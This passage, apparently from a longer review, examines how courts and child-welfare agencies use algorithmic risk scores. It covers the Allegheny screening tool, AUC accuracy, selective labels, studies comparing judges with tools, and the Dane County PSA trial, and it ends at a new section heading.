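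Pennsylvania took much longer to adopt a tool with less authority than Virginia's worksheet. In 2010 its legislature ordered the state's sentencing commission to produce a risk instrument for judges. The commission spent nine years on drafts and hearings, at which many speakers warned that the instrument would reproduce racial disparities in policing and prosecution. It approved a version in 2019 that took effect in July 2020. The instrument identifies defendants whose risk appears unusually high or low and suggests that the judge get more information about them before sentencing, but it doesn't propose a sentence.

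Official support for considering risk has grown. *Judging Risk* notes that the 2017 revision of the Model Penal Code, an influential template for state criminal law, prominently endorsed it. The First Step Act, a major federal sentencing reform, goes further by tying some prison credits to a risk score.

### Child-welfare checklists and the Allegheny tool

Most child-welfare agencies had some kind of risk tool before anyone offered them a predictive algorithm. According to a 2024 research summary by the Allegheny County Department of Human Services, about two thirds of states use a version of Structured Decision Making (SDM), which includes a risk checklist that caseworkers fill in by hand. Most other states have written their own checklists. The department runs a rival kind of tool, so it has an interest in pointing out the faults of these checklists, but its criticisms are reasonable. A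 form that workers must finish quickly leaves things out, and some items depend on the worker's opinion.

Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, had no such checklist. Its hotline staff were supposed to look through years of records before deciding whether to investigate a report, but with more than 80 of these decisions a day, they could not read everything. In August 2016 the county introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which searches the records automatically. It covers reports of neglect and similar concerns, which Pennsylvania law allows a county to investigate or dismiss. Reports of physical or sexual abuse go through a separate process.

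The developers built the first version from nearly 77,000 reports made between 2010 and 2014. They searched about 800 pieces of information on each report for those that best predicted what happened to the child. The data included birth, Medicaid, mental health, jail and probation records, as the Associated Press described in *An Algorithm That Screens for Child Neglect Raises Concerns* (2022). At first the tool also forecast whether someone would report the child again. The county dropped that outcome because a high score could reflect something other than serious abuse or neglect.

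The tool now estimates the chance that a judge will order the child's removal from home within two years. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* describes this as the likelihood of the child "experiencing harm". The two are not quite the same, because a court may remove a child who would have been safe at home or leave one who is in danger.

Suppose a teacher reports that two children, aged 8 and 11, keep coming to school hungry. The call screener confirms who lives in the home, checks their names against the county's data and runs the tool, which produces a score from 1 to 20. If the score is between 13 and 17, the screener sees the number and considers it along with the teacher's report. If it is 18 or more, the screener sees the label "high-risk protocol" instead, and the software selects an investigation by default. If it is 12 or less,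 the label is "low-risk protocol" and the default is not to investigate.

The low-risk default also requires every child in the home to be at least 7, and the high-risk default requires at least one child under 16. A supervisor can override either default. Investigators never see the score, so it cannot directly influence any later decision about removing the children.

These defaults create a weak presumption in favor of following the Allegheny score, giving it more authority than most bail scores have. Supervisors still overrode about a quarter of the "mandatory" investigations in an early study that the county cites. The county defends the tool by noting that, before 2016, screeners investigated almost half of the lowest-risk reports and dismissed a quarter of the highest-risk ones. But the county apparently used the tool's own scores to determine which reports were high-risk, so the figures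 measure how often screeners' decisions differed from the tool's scores, not which were right.

Other agencies have copied the idea with mixed results. By 2024 Larimer, Douglas and Arapahoe counties in Colorado were using similar tools. So was Los Angeles County, whose pilot picked out the riskiest cases among families already under investigation. Oregon introduced a statewide screening tool in 2018 but retired it in 2022. Illinois, the pioneer in parole prediction, dropped its child-welfare model. A plan in New Zealand collapsed after the responsible minister objected, "These are children, not lab rats." California paid $195,273 towards developing a child-welfare model and stopped after examining its effects on racial equity.

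According to an American Civil Liberties Union count cited by the Associated Press, at least 26 states and Washington, D.C., had considered algorithmic tools for child welfare, and at least 11 had deployed them. The count understates the use of risk tools because it leaves out checklists such as SDM. California was already using SDM when it gave up on its predictive model, and Oregon moved its hotline to SDM when it retired its algorithm. An agency that rejects an algorithm therefore usually still has a risk tool, and judges can usually still ignore the PSA in courts that adopt it. Across all four settings, many agencies and courts use the tools, but far fewer are bound by them. Erin Dalton, who runs Allegheny's department, told the Associated Press that a county could let a tool like hers make the decision by itself, but she doubted that any would.

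## How large the accuracy advantage is in public decisions

Officials may have kept the final decision because risk scores are not accurate enough to replace their judgment. Grove and colleagues found that formulas had only a modest average advantage across all fields, and a judge has little reason to defer to a tool that is barely better than she is. Testing this explanation requires measuring how well both the tools and unaided judges predict. Researchers have often measured the tools, but judges are harder to study because they seldom write down a forecast, and when they jail someone, nobody learns what that person would have done if released.

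### What an AUC of 0.70 means for 1,000 people

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi collect the main AUC figures for criminal justice. A systematic review of six pretrial tools, including the PSA, found values from 0.64 to 0.73. Another review, of nine tools used in sentencing, found values from 0.42 (worse than guessing) to 0.82. In studies of more than 500 people, the range was 0.57 to 0.75. An older analysis of 68 studies from thirteen countries found averages of 0.66 for offending in general, 0.72 for violent offending and 0.74 for sexual offending.

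The federal parole checklist of 1974 had an AUC of about 0.67. It predicted a different outcome in a different population than later tools do, so the comparison is rough, but it doesn't suggest that fifty years of work have made these forecasts much better. Accuracy is limited partly because most studies measure reoffending by new arrests or convictions. Many crimes never reach the police, and the number of arrests depends partly on how many officers work in an area, so even someone who knew exactly who would commit a crime would make mistakes about who would be arrested.

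A tool with an AUC near 0.70 can correctly classify about 65 percent of the people who would reoffend if released and about 65 percent of those who would not. A tool with an AUC near 0.80 can correctly classify about 72 percent of each group.

| | AUC near 0.70 | AUC near 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| People flagged as likely to reoffend | 440 | 412 |
| Flagged, and would reoffend | 195 | 216 |
| Flagged, but would not reoffend | 245 | 196 |
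| Not flagged, but would reoffend | 105 | 84 |

The weaker tool is informative, since 195 of the 440 people it flags would reoffend, compared with about 132 of 440 picked at random from the same group. But 56 percent of the people it flags would not reoffend. An official who follows up the flagged cases will therefore find the tool wrong more often than right, and may reasonably not want to be bound by it. Even the better tool is right about only 52 percent of the people it flags.

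The difference between the tools looks small for 1,000 people, but it adds up over the number of cases that courts handle. New York City's courts made 758,027 pretrial release decisions in the five years to November 2013, or about 150,000 a year (Rambachan and Ludwig, 2024, *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*). If the defendants resembled the people in the example, the better tool would correctly flag about 3,200 more people each year and wrongly flag about 7,400 fewer. The resemblance is fairly close, because about a third of the defendants whom judges released in the main sample missed court or were arrested again.

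### Comparing a tool with judges when some outcomes are missing

The table compares one tool with another, but a court deciding how much authority to give a tool needs to compare the tool with its judges. That comparison is hard because of selective labels, a problem that arises when a human decision determines whether the outcome can be observed. Court records show when a released defendant skips court, but they can't show whether a detained defendant would have come back, so researchers can't tell which detentions were mistakes.

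The people whose outcomes are missing also differ from the rest. In Rambachan and Ludwig's main sample, judges detained 28 percent of defendants. Of those they detained, 79 percent had missed a court date before, compared with 41 percent of those they released. A researcher who assumes that detained defendants would have behaved like released ones with the same recorded facts may underestimate the risk the detained defendants posed. For example, a judge may have detained one of two apparently identical men because he was drunk at the hearing, which no database recorded.

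In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) partly got round this problem using bail cases from New York City. Courts there assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so different judges should have seen similar defendants. Some judges were much more lenient than others. Suppose a lenient judge and a strict judge each hear 1,000 cases. The lenient judge releases 900 people, of whom 140 miss court, and the strict judge releases 800, of whom 115 miss court.

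Suppose an algorithm starts with the 900 people the lenient judge released and detains the 100 with the highest predicted risk. If 50 of those 100 missed court, so did 90 of the remaining 800. The algorithm would then release as many people as the strict judge, with 25 fewer missed court dates. Every outcome in this comparison is known because the lenient judge released all 900.

The method cannot show how people whom even the lenient judges detained would have behaved if released. Corrections for missing outcomes usually assume that everyone had some chance of release, but *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that this assumption fails when experts agree about a case or the law forbids bail. For these defendants, Kleinberg and colleagues ran simulations under several assumptions about how much the judges knew that the data did not record.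 *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) notes that every method of filling in missing outcomes depends on assumptions that nobody can verify.

In the simulation, following the algorithm would have let New York cut crime by up to 24.7 percent while detaining the same number of people, or cut detention by up to 41.9 percent with no increase in crime. The study's measure of crime consisted mostly of failures to appear in court, so the first figure does not predict a similar fall in offenses such as robbery. The algorithm could also achieve these gains while reducing racial disparities. According to *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019), Black and Hispanic defendants made up nearly 90 percent of the jail population and would have benefited most from the fall in detention.

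A tool does not need to be especially accurate to produce gains of this size. A model that Rambachan and Ludwig built from the same New York data had an AUC of 0.69, which is ordinary for a pretrial tool. The AUC measures how close a tool comes to ranking people perfectly by risk, but the gain from using the tool depends on how badly judges rank them. New York's judges gave too much weight to the current charge and too little to the defendant's record, so they tended to release high-risk people who faced a minor charge and detain low-risk people who faced a serious one. Strict judges detained extra people at all levels of predicted risk instead of simply setting a lower limit on acceptable risk. Kleinberg and colleagues also trained a model to imitate the judges' decisions, and it did better than the judges, much as Goldberg's models of experts had outperformed the experts in 1970.

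### Which judges make mistakes, and about whom

Kleinberg and colleagues treated the judges as a single group. Rambachan (2022), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, objects that this requires strong assumptions. All judges must weigh a missed court date against a needless detention in the same way, for every kind of defendant, and must be equally good at picking up information that is not in the records. If a judge is deliberately gentler with teenagers, the comparison could count her leniency as a mistake in prediction.

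In his own test, Rambachan gives each judge the benefit of the doubt. He compares defendants who share characteristics that might affect her priorities, such as race and age group, and sorts them by predicted risk. Because cases are randomly assigned, he can calculate the highest rate at which the people she detained could have missed court if released. If people she released missed court more often than that, she detained the safer group and released the riskier one. Neither unusual priorities nor private information about the defendants could explain this, provided that her priorities depend only on the shared characteristics.

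Rambachan and Ludwig applied the test to the 25 judges with the most cases, who together had heard 243,118. At least five of the judges (20 percent) failed after a correction for running many tests, and about half failed without it. The 20 percent is a minimum because a judge who predicts badly can still pass if her mistakes are small or the missing outcomes leave them in doubt. When the outcome included new arrests as well as missed court dates, at least 64 percent failed.

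The judges made their largest errors with defendants in the top or bottom fifth of predicted risk. They treated these defendants too much like everyone else, detaining some who were very safe and releasing some who were very likely to miss court. The test detected no mistakes in their decisions about defendants in the middle.

Rambachan then simulated replacing the judges who had failed. When the algorithm decided only the cases at the two extremes, the result was never worse than leaving the judges in charge and could be up to 20 percent better, on a measure that combines missed court dates with the number of people detained. When it decided every case, the result depended on how much harm one attributes to a needless detention, and for some values it was up to 25 percent worse. These worst-case figures assume that detained people, if released, would have behaved in the least favorable way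 the data allow. A loss therefore means only that the data cannot rule out the algorithm doing worse than the judges.

The evidence therefore favors the algorithm most clearly in the cases that are easiest to classify. It comes from a model that researchers built for the purpose, in one city, before New York changed its bail law in 2019. Tools in use may do worse. In one comparison that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe, the PSA's recommendations alone produced more errors than the judges did.

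### Volunteers against COMPAS

The best-known argument that the advantage is small comes from Dressel and Farid's *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism* (2018), which compared COMPAS, a commercial tool, with untrained people rather than judges. COMPAS had by then assessed more than a million offenders, according to Dartmouth's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018). Dressel and Farid recruited 400 people online and showed each of them short descriptions of 50 real defendants from Broward County, Florida, including their age, sex, current charge and earlier offences. Participants predicted whether each defendant would commit another crime within two years, and were told after each answer whether they were right.

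Individual participants in Dressel and Farid's study were right 62 percent of the time on average, compared with 65 percent for COMPAS. The majority vote of 20 people on each defendant was right 67 percent of the time. A simple formula using only age and number of previous convictions did nearly as well as COMPAS, which has 137 items. In Route Fifty's *A Popular Algorithm Is No Better at Predicting Crimes Than Random People* (2018), Farid asked how a judge should weigh software that rates a defendant high-risk if 20 random people online would say the same.

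The experiment made the volunteers' task unusually easy. Someone had already picked out the few facts that best predict reoffending, which is much of what a formula does. The volunteers also got immediate feedback, whereas a judge may wait months to learn how a released defendant behaved and never learns how those she detained would have behaved. Almost half of the defendants reoffended, so volunteers who did not know the base rate could predict that half would reoffend and be close to the actual rate.

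Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, changed these conditions one at a time, collecting 32,250 predictions from 645 people. When they used Dressel and Farid's data and gave immediate feedback, they nearly reproduced the earlier result, with people 64 percent accurate and COMPAS 65 percent. In three other sets of cases, the algorithms were more accurate than people. One set concerned violent reoffending in Broward County, where the base rate was only 11 percent. COMPAS was right 89 percent of the time, while people were right 83 percent of the time with feedback and 60 percent without it. Participants greatly overestimated the risk even though the instructions repeatedly stated the base rate.

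Predicting that nobody would reoffend is also right 89 percent of the time, so that victory is less impressive than it sounds. Testing how well people and models rank offenders by risk is more informative. In another set of cases, Lin and colleagues gave people ten additional facts about each offender, on topics such as work and drug use. The half of the offenders whom people considered riskiest included 58 percent of those who went back to prison, hardly better than the 50 percent expected from chance. The half that an established risk tool ranked highest included 74 percent, and the half ranked highest by Lin and colleagues' own statistical model included 80 percent. The extra facts improved the model's ranking but barely improved people's.

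The earlier team disputed these findings, Scientific American reported, but both sides agreed that neither people nor algorithms come close to perfect prediction. *Can nonexperts really emulate statistical learning methods?* (Bansak 2018) returned to the original data and used the share of the 20 volunteers who predicted a new crime as the crowd's estimate of the probability. The crowd's AUC was 0.71, about the same as that of statistical models, but its probabilities were less reliable because too many were close to 0 or 100 percent, a weakness its accuracy figures did not show. A court could not safely use them to release everyone below a 20 percent risk.

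None of these volunteers were judges, who have more experience but much messier information. The experiments suggest that people can match a formula when someone selects the relevant facts for them and corrects them as they go, but courts rarely provide either.

### How predictable are individual lives?

If people and formulas both do only moderately well, the outcomes may be hard to predict from any information an agency could collect. Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* by setting hundreds of researchers the same problem. The data came from the Fragile Families study, which had followed thousands of children born in large US cities around 2000. Its staff had interviewed the children, their parents and their teachers, and had tested the children at home and observed their surroundings.

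The organisers released 12,942 pieces of information on each of 4,242 families, nearly all from before the child turned ten. Teams had to predict six outcomes at age 15, including the child's school grades, whether the family had been evicted, and whether the main caregiver had lost a job. They could see the outcomes for half the families and had to predict the rest. In all, 160 teams entered, many using advanced machine-learning methods.

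Salganik and colleagues scored the predictions on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than predicting the average for everyone. The best entries scored about 0.2 for grades and for material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A basic model that used four facts, three about the mother at the child's birth and one about the child or family when the child was nine, did almost as well as the best entries and beat many of the others. The teams' forecasts were closer to one another than to the truth. They tended to be wrong about the same families, especially those that had experienced something unusual, such as an eviction.

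A score of 0.05 does not necessarily mean that a forecast is useless. The weaker tool in the example of 1,000 people would score only about 0.08 on the same scale if it forecast a 44 percent risk for everyone it flagged and 19 percent for everyone else, yet it would find many more reoffenders than random selection. The challenge did not test caseworkers' forecasts, so it cannot show whether they would have done better. Its results do cast doubt on the hope that more data and cleverer methods will soon bring forecasts close to certainty. Salganik and colleagues warned agencies in criminal justice and child protection to check whether a complex model beats a simple one, or their own experts, before paying for it.

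Recent research gives little reason to think that newer models have raised this ceiling in the courts. In their 2026 review, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call the evidence mixed on whether machine learning predicts crime better than older methods. They suggest that its advantage is greatest with complicated material such as text, audio and video, whereas most risk tools use a short list of facts such as age, record and employment. A model with only those facts has few hidden patterns to find. The comparisons they cite date from 2017 to 2021, so none tested current language models, which could read a whole case file. Such a model might find useful information that no checklist records, but it would still be limited to what the file contains. Courts would also still not know how the people they had detained would have behaved if released.

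### Does a small advantage explain advisory use?

Doubt about whether algorithms are more accurate than judges explains some of the courts' caution. For a defendant of middling risk, Rambachan's results give a court no clear reason to prefer an algorithm to a judge. A court that buys a tool without comparing it with its own judges cannot be sure the tool is better, and a simple tool like the PSA may not be.

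Weak forecasts are a reason to distrust judges as well as tools. If a tool with an AUC of 0.70 is too inaccurate to decide whether someone goes to jail, a judge who ranks defendants less accurately is not a safer choice. Someone has to decide, so the two should be compared by how many mistakes they make and how harmful those mistakes are. In New York, the estimated difference between them amounted to thousands of people in jail.

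Consumer lenders have for decades used credit scores, which also make many mistakes, to approve or refuse many applications without a loan officer's judgment. Lenders often have fuller records than courts do, and their scores may rank people better, but with any cut-off they still refuse many applicants who would have repaid. Like courts, they have a selective-labels problem, since they don't see whether the people they refused would have repaid. They use the scores anyway because a slightly better ranking saves money across thousands of loans, and they can see the saving in their accounts. Courts have no similar accounts for comparing the harm of a missed hearing with the harm of a month in jail.

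If accuracy were the main obstacle, courts would have let the tools decide the cases where their advantage is clearest and kept the rest. Kentucky does roughly this at the low end of the risk scale, where it releases some defendants automatically, but few other places have tried it. Rambachan and Ludwig, who measured the advantage, did not propose going further. They called full reliance on the algorithm a "thought exercise" and wrote that in practice "judges will of course be the final deciders".

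## What happens when judges may overrule a score

Researchers who have studied what happens when judges override risk scores have mostly found that the overrides make decisions less accurate or fail to improve them. In theory, a judge who sees a score should do at least as well as the score alone, because she also has the police report and whatever the defence lawyer tells her. She could follow the score in most cases and depart from it only when she knows something important that it leaves out.

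### Sixty-two bail judges and one algorithm

The most detailed evidence comes from *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023), which studied 37,855 bail cases in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. The city's tool added up points for age, criminal record and charges to give each defendant two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new arrest. It recommended detention for defendants who scored 6 for a new arrest, about 16 percent of cases, and release for everyone else, sometimes with regular check-ins. Judges could override the tool for any reason, and they overrode 12 percent of its recommendations to release and 54 percent of its recommendations to detain.

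This city was a good place to test overrides. The law allowed judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would miss court or be arrested again, so they had no legitimate aim that the score ignored. Judges usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which took less than five minutes by video, so the researchers could read most of what the judges had read. The court ran day and night with judges on rotating shifts, so which judge a defendant got was more or less random, and judges on similar shifts saw similar defendants.

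A judge may override the tool because she is stricter or more lenient than its designers, without making a forecasting mistake. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the tool at her own release rate. If she released 80 percent of defendants, they estimated how the 80 percent with the lowest scores would have behaved. If the people she released got into more trouble than that group would have, she was worse than the tool at identifying risky defendants.

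Judges had detained some of the low-scoring people, so nobody knows how they would have behaved if released. To get around this problem of selective labels, the researchers took all the defendants at or below a given score and plotted each judge's release rate for them against the share of those released who got into trouble. They drew a line through the points and extended it to a release rate of 100%. Many judges released nearly all the low-scoring defendants, so the extension was short.

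By this estimate, 14.7 percent of all defendants would have missed court or been arrested again if the judges had released everyone. The judges kept 17 percent of defendants in jail, but the rate among those they released was no lower, at 15.9 percent.

On average, misconduct rates among the people judges released were 2.4 percentage points higher than under the tool at the same release rates. Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90 percent of the judges did worse than the tool, and that 69 percent did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random. The 69 percent estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of 14 points.

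These results depend on the extended lines. Without using the random assignment or assuming anything about the detained defendants, one could conclude only that between 0 and 98 percent of judges did worse. But when the researchers extended the lines only as far as the most lenient judge, and allowed for the best and worst possible behaviour by the remaining defendants, the share was still at least 87 percent. It was 91 percent when they gave more weight to the most harmful offences, so the judges were not simply accepting missed court dates to prevent serious crime.

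### What the better judges did differently

About 10 percent of the judges did better than the tool. Judges who did well in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second half, so this was not just luck. The better judges overrode the tool about as often as the others did and had similar experience and politics. Former police officers were less likely to be among them, and no other background made a clear difference.

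The better and worse judges treated the facts in the score almost alike. Both were 13 to 15 percentage points less likely to release a defendant who was already on probation or parole than another defendant with the same score, even though the score already included this fact. Suppose 30 percent of people with a certain score get into trouble, partly because many of them are on parole. A judge who raises her estimate to 40 percent because a defendant is on parole has counted that fact twice, unless the tool gave it too little weight. Anwar and colleagues found a similar habit among judges elsewhere, who often departed from a tool's recommendation because they penalised criminal history and the seriousness of the charge more than the tool did.

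This double counting did only modest damage. The judges differed more in how they used facts outside the score. Angelova and colleagues built a model that predicted each group's decisions from only the facts used in the score, much as Goldberg had modelled experts in 1970. The better judges outperformed the model of their own decisions, but the worse judges fell short of theirs. The worse judges' misconduct rate was 3.5 points above the tool's, and their regular habits explained only about 1 point of that gap, even when the model included other facts from the written reports. Most of the rest was inconsistency, or noise.

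The worse judges also misjudged some risk factors. They were less willing than the better judges to release people who had no telephone number or lived in another state, although neither fact predicted risk well. They were more willing to release people accused of violence against an adult, although that accusation did predict risk. In a survey, they rated demographic factors such as race as more important than the better judges did, and mental health, drug use and the ability to pay bail as less important.

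They also reacted to vivid events. Sometimes a judge hears the case of a person arrested for homicide or another serious violent crime while on pretrial release. Usually a different judge had released that person, and the case gives almost no information about the next defendant. Yet over the following four shifts, the worse judges' release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points, while the better judges' rate hardly changed. Across all judges, the rate fell more for non-white defendants, by 10 points. Release rates were back to normal by the fourth shift, so a defendant's chance of release depended partly on the week he was arrested.

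Some of the better judges' success may come from the conditions they set rather than from forecasting. They set money bail less often and ordered supervision or drug or alcohol treatment more often. If treatment keeps people out of trouble, a judge who orders it will see less misconduct among her defendants even if she is no better at identifying the risky ones.

A court that wanted to leave discretion only with its better judges would struggle to identify them. Angelova and colleagues could estimate how many judges beat the tool, but their estimates for individual judges were generally too imprecise to show reliably which ones did.

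### Using a score selectively

The judges in that city had one lawful aim, but sentencing judges have several. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) found that Virginia's judges followed the state's risk tool when it suited those aims.

The tool clearly influenced judges. Stevenson and Doleac compared people convicted of non-violent offences whose scores fell just above or below the cutoff for recommending an alternative to prison or jail. The two groups were almost equally risky, but those who got the recommendation were 6 percentage points less likely to be locked up, and their sentences were about 23 percent shorter. Even so, judges diverted fewer than half of the people the tool recommended for diversion.

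Stevenson and Doleac estimated the tool's overall effect by comparing sentences before and after it arrived, with ineligible offenders as a control group. Judges had shifted prison and jail time from low-scoring to high-scoring people, so the total stayed the same. Reoffending should have fallen if the scores had helped judges lock up riskier people, but there was no robust evidence that it did. Judges also seemed to use the tool less over the years. In the version they published in 2024, Stevenson and Doleac again report no detectable gain in public safety and no fall in incarceration.

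Age explains much of this. Young people reoffend more, so nearly every risk tool gives them higher scores. But judges have long treated youth as a reason for mercy because they consider the young less blameworthy. If judges had followed the tool fully, the chance of incarceration for defendants under 23 would have risen by 15 percentage points relative to older defendants. It rose by only 4 points because judges used their discretion to spare many of them. Stevenson and Doleac argue, as Rambachan does, that researchers may mistake this mercy for bad forecasting and so overestimate a tool's benefits.

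The objection applies less to Angelova and colleagues' finding that at least 74 percent of judges did worse than the tool even within groups of defendants sorted by age, race, education or seriousness of charge. A judge who is more lenient with young defendants, for example, still has to choose which of them to release.

In the Virginia courts where the tool had the most influence, racial disparities grew after its introduction. Black defendants had higher scores on average, and judges were also more likely to be lenient with a high-scoring white defendant than with a black defendant who had the same score.

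How much judges follow a score also depends on how a court presents it. Kentucky bail judges already received a forecast rating each defendant as low, moderate or high risk. In June 2011, a new policy added a recommendation not to set money bail for low- or moderate-risk defendants, without changing how the tool calculated the forecasts. Albright (2025) used this change to separate the effect of a recommendation from the effect of a forecast in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*.

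After the change, decisions not to set money bail rose by about 50 percent for low- and moderate-risk defendants compared with high-risk ones. The policy also required judges to consider risk, so some of that increase came from judges who had previously ignored the forecasts. Albright estimated that judges already used the forecasts in about 80 percent of cases before the change. After the other cases are accounted for, the recommendation itself raised lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent among defendants near the cutoff between moderate and high risk.

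Albright also looked at people charged with misdemeanours who had no convictions, missed court dates or other risk factors. Any judge could see without a tool that they were low-risk, so judges can't have learned anything new about them from the recommendation. Yet lenient decisions for them rose by about 15 points. Albright's explanation is that the recommendation gave judges some protection from blame if a release went wrong. Whatever the reason, the wording of the recommendation, rather than the forecast, changed these decisions, so a trial of a tool partly tests how the court words its advice.

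### A randomized trial in Wisconsin

Researchers have also tested the PSA in a randomized trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, court staff calculated the PSA for each eligible defendant but gave it to the court only if the case number ended in an even digit (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*). The official at the hearing, called a commissioner, then chose between cash bail and a "signature bond", a signed promise to return. A local grid turned the PSA's scores into a recommendation of one or the other.

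Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed the first 1,891 cases. The judge's decision differed from the PSA's recommendation in 30 percent of cases when the judge was not shown the PSA, and in about 25 percent when the judge was. They counted a decision as wrong if it imposed bail on someone who would have stayed out of trouble without it, or gave a signature bond to someone who would get into trouble on one. Showing the judge the PSA made no detectable difference to the share of wrong decisions.

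They also estimated what would have happened if the PSA's recommendation had been followed in every case. There would have been more needless bail than under the judge's decisions, and a higher overall error rate on new violent crime. The judge was the better choice for anyone who considers a needless bail order about as bad as a wrongly granted signature bond, or worse.

This result need not contradict the finding that most judges do worse than a score, because the two studies made different comparisons. Angelova and colleagues held the release rate constant. In Dane County, the grid was stricter than the judge. In cases where the judge did not see the PSA, the grid recommended cash bail for 36 percent of people, while the judge imposed it on 25 percent. Only about 5 percent of defendants were arrested for a new violent crime, so whichever of the two required bail more often was almost bound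 to make more errors on that measure, however well it ranked people by risk. The trial is good evidence against letting that grid decide, but it doesn't establish that the judge was better at telling who was risky.

Very few people made the decisions in this trial. All the hearings took place in one county, and Ben-Michael and colleagues describe "the same human judge" deciding with and without the score, although the final report refers to commissioners in the plural. A large number of cases does not make up for this, because one or a few officials may use a score quite differently from others. Performance varied widely among the 62 judges in the mid-Atlantic city.

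The final results were much the same (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*). Commissioners who saw the PSA moved towards its recommendations. Among people with a score of 5 out of 6 for new crime, 45 percent got a signature bond when the commissioner saw the PSA, compared with 58 percent when the commissioner did not. But 28 percent of defendants in the PSA group and 27 percent in the other group were accused of a new crime, a difference that could easily be chance. There was also no detectable change in missed court dates, days in jail or racial disparities.

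Danser and colleagues suggest two explanations. One is that the PSA ranked people poorly in Dane County, where those with high scores for missing court missed it only a little more often than those with low scores. The other is that the kind of bail made little difference, since they estimate that it would have changed the behavior of only about 5 percent of defendants. If so, even a perfect forecast could have prevented very little.

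A third possibility is that commissioners relied on the score in the wrong cases. In a hearing described by the Associated Press (2019), a commissioner called the decision "a close call" and said he would go along with the PSA. But in New York, Rambachan's test detected judges' clearest mistakes among people at the two extremes of risk, and none among those in the middle. A judge who consults a score only in close cases may therefore be using it where it helps least. Ben-Michael and colleagues estimated that the PSA was worth showing only for people with high scores and a flag for violence, and that restricting it to them would have reduced errors by about one percentage point.

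### People and AI in other tasks

Like bail judges, people in other settings often do worse than the tool that advises them. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) gathers 370 separate results from 106 experiments, dated 2020 to 2023, that measured the performance of people alone, an AI system alone, and the two together. The tasks ranged from medical diagnosis to spotting fake reviews.

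In the experiments, people with AI did 0.64 of a standard deviation better on average than people alone, but 0.23 of a standard deviation worse than the better of the two alone, people or AI. So on average there was no complementarity, which would require the combination to outperform both.

The result depended on whether the person or the AI was more accurate alone. In one experiment, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent, and the two together 69 percent. In another task from that experiment, identifying birds in photographs, people were right 81 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent, and the two together 90 percent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that only people who are good at a task can tell when to trust the machine. If that is right, a pair is most likely to be more accurate than either member alone when the person is the better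 of the two. Advice from a good tool could still help weaker judges, as it helped people with the hotel reviews, but their decisions would be less accurate than the tool's own.

In more than 95 percent of the systems reviewed, a person made the final choice, as a judge does in court. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference.

Practice with feedback might help. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the review and found that only 10 had told participants whether their answers were right. With this feedback, people and AI together tended to do slightly better than the better of the two alone, and without it, slightly worse. The difference was largest when participants also saw explanations, perhaps because feedback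 let them learn which explanations to trust. The evidence is tentative because none of the experiments tested feedback by giving it to only some participants.

Courts resemble the experiments without feedback, because judges seldom learn whether their forecasts were right.

### Why no fixed way of combining forecasts is safe

Better training might remove noise and double counting, but a difficulty unrelated to human weakness would remain. In *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2025) imagine forecasters who are all perfectly calibrated, meaning that the percentages they give match how often the events happen. A fixed rule, such as averaging the forecasts or following the most confident forecaster, then turns the forecasts into a single yes-or-no prediction.

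Suppose two courts each have 200 defendants, a judge and a tool. In both courts, the judge and the tool each give 150 defendants a 20 percent chance of failing and the other 50 a 60 percent chance, and both are perfectly calibrated. They sometimes give the same defendant different figures, and in half of those cases the judge's figure is higher.

| | Court A | Court B |
|---|---|---|
| Both say 20% | 100 people, none fail | 130 people, 30 fail |
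| One says 20%, the other 60% | 100 people, 60 fail | 40 people, none fail |
| Both say 60% | Nobody | 30 people, all fail |
| **Correct predictions** | | |
| Judge alone, or tool alone | 75% | 75% |
| Average the two forecasts | 70% | 85% |
| Predict failure if either says 60% | 80% | 65% |

In Court A, averaging does worse than the judge or the tool alone. When one forecast is 20 percent and the other is 60, the average is 40, so the rule predicts success for all 100 of these people, and 60 of them fail. Following the more confident forecast gives the same result, because 20 percent is further from 50 percent than 60 percent is. A court could instead predict failure whenever either forecaster does, which works well in Court A but badly in Court B. A judge can't tell from the forecasts which court she is in, because in both courts she and the tool make the same forecasts equally often and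 are equally well calibrated.

Peng and colleagues prove that this problem is general. Unless a fixed rule for combining forecasts essentially always follows the same forecaster, it will, in some setting, do worse than the least accurate of them. The only exception is when a calibrated forecaster gives a chance of exactly 0 or 100 percent, which is always safe to believe; 95 percent isn't enough. Good forecasts from each side therefore don't guarantee a good combination, but the theorem doesn't imply that combinations usually fail, and Court B is an example of a good one.

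Courts could solve this problem by learning whether the judge or the score tends to be right when the two disagree, but that is hard to learn. If the tool recommends releasing a man and the judge detains him, nobody finds out which was right. Peng and colleagues suggest an arrangement that needs less information, in which one side normally decides and the other steps in only to correct obvious errors. Under this arrangement, a judge would follow the score unless she knew something that practically settled the matter. The judges in the mid-Atlantic city overruled the score much more freely, rejecting more than half of the recommendations to detain.

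### How advisory use can hide a tool's advantage

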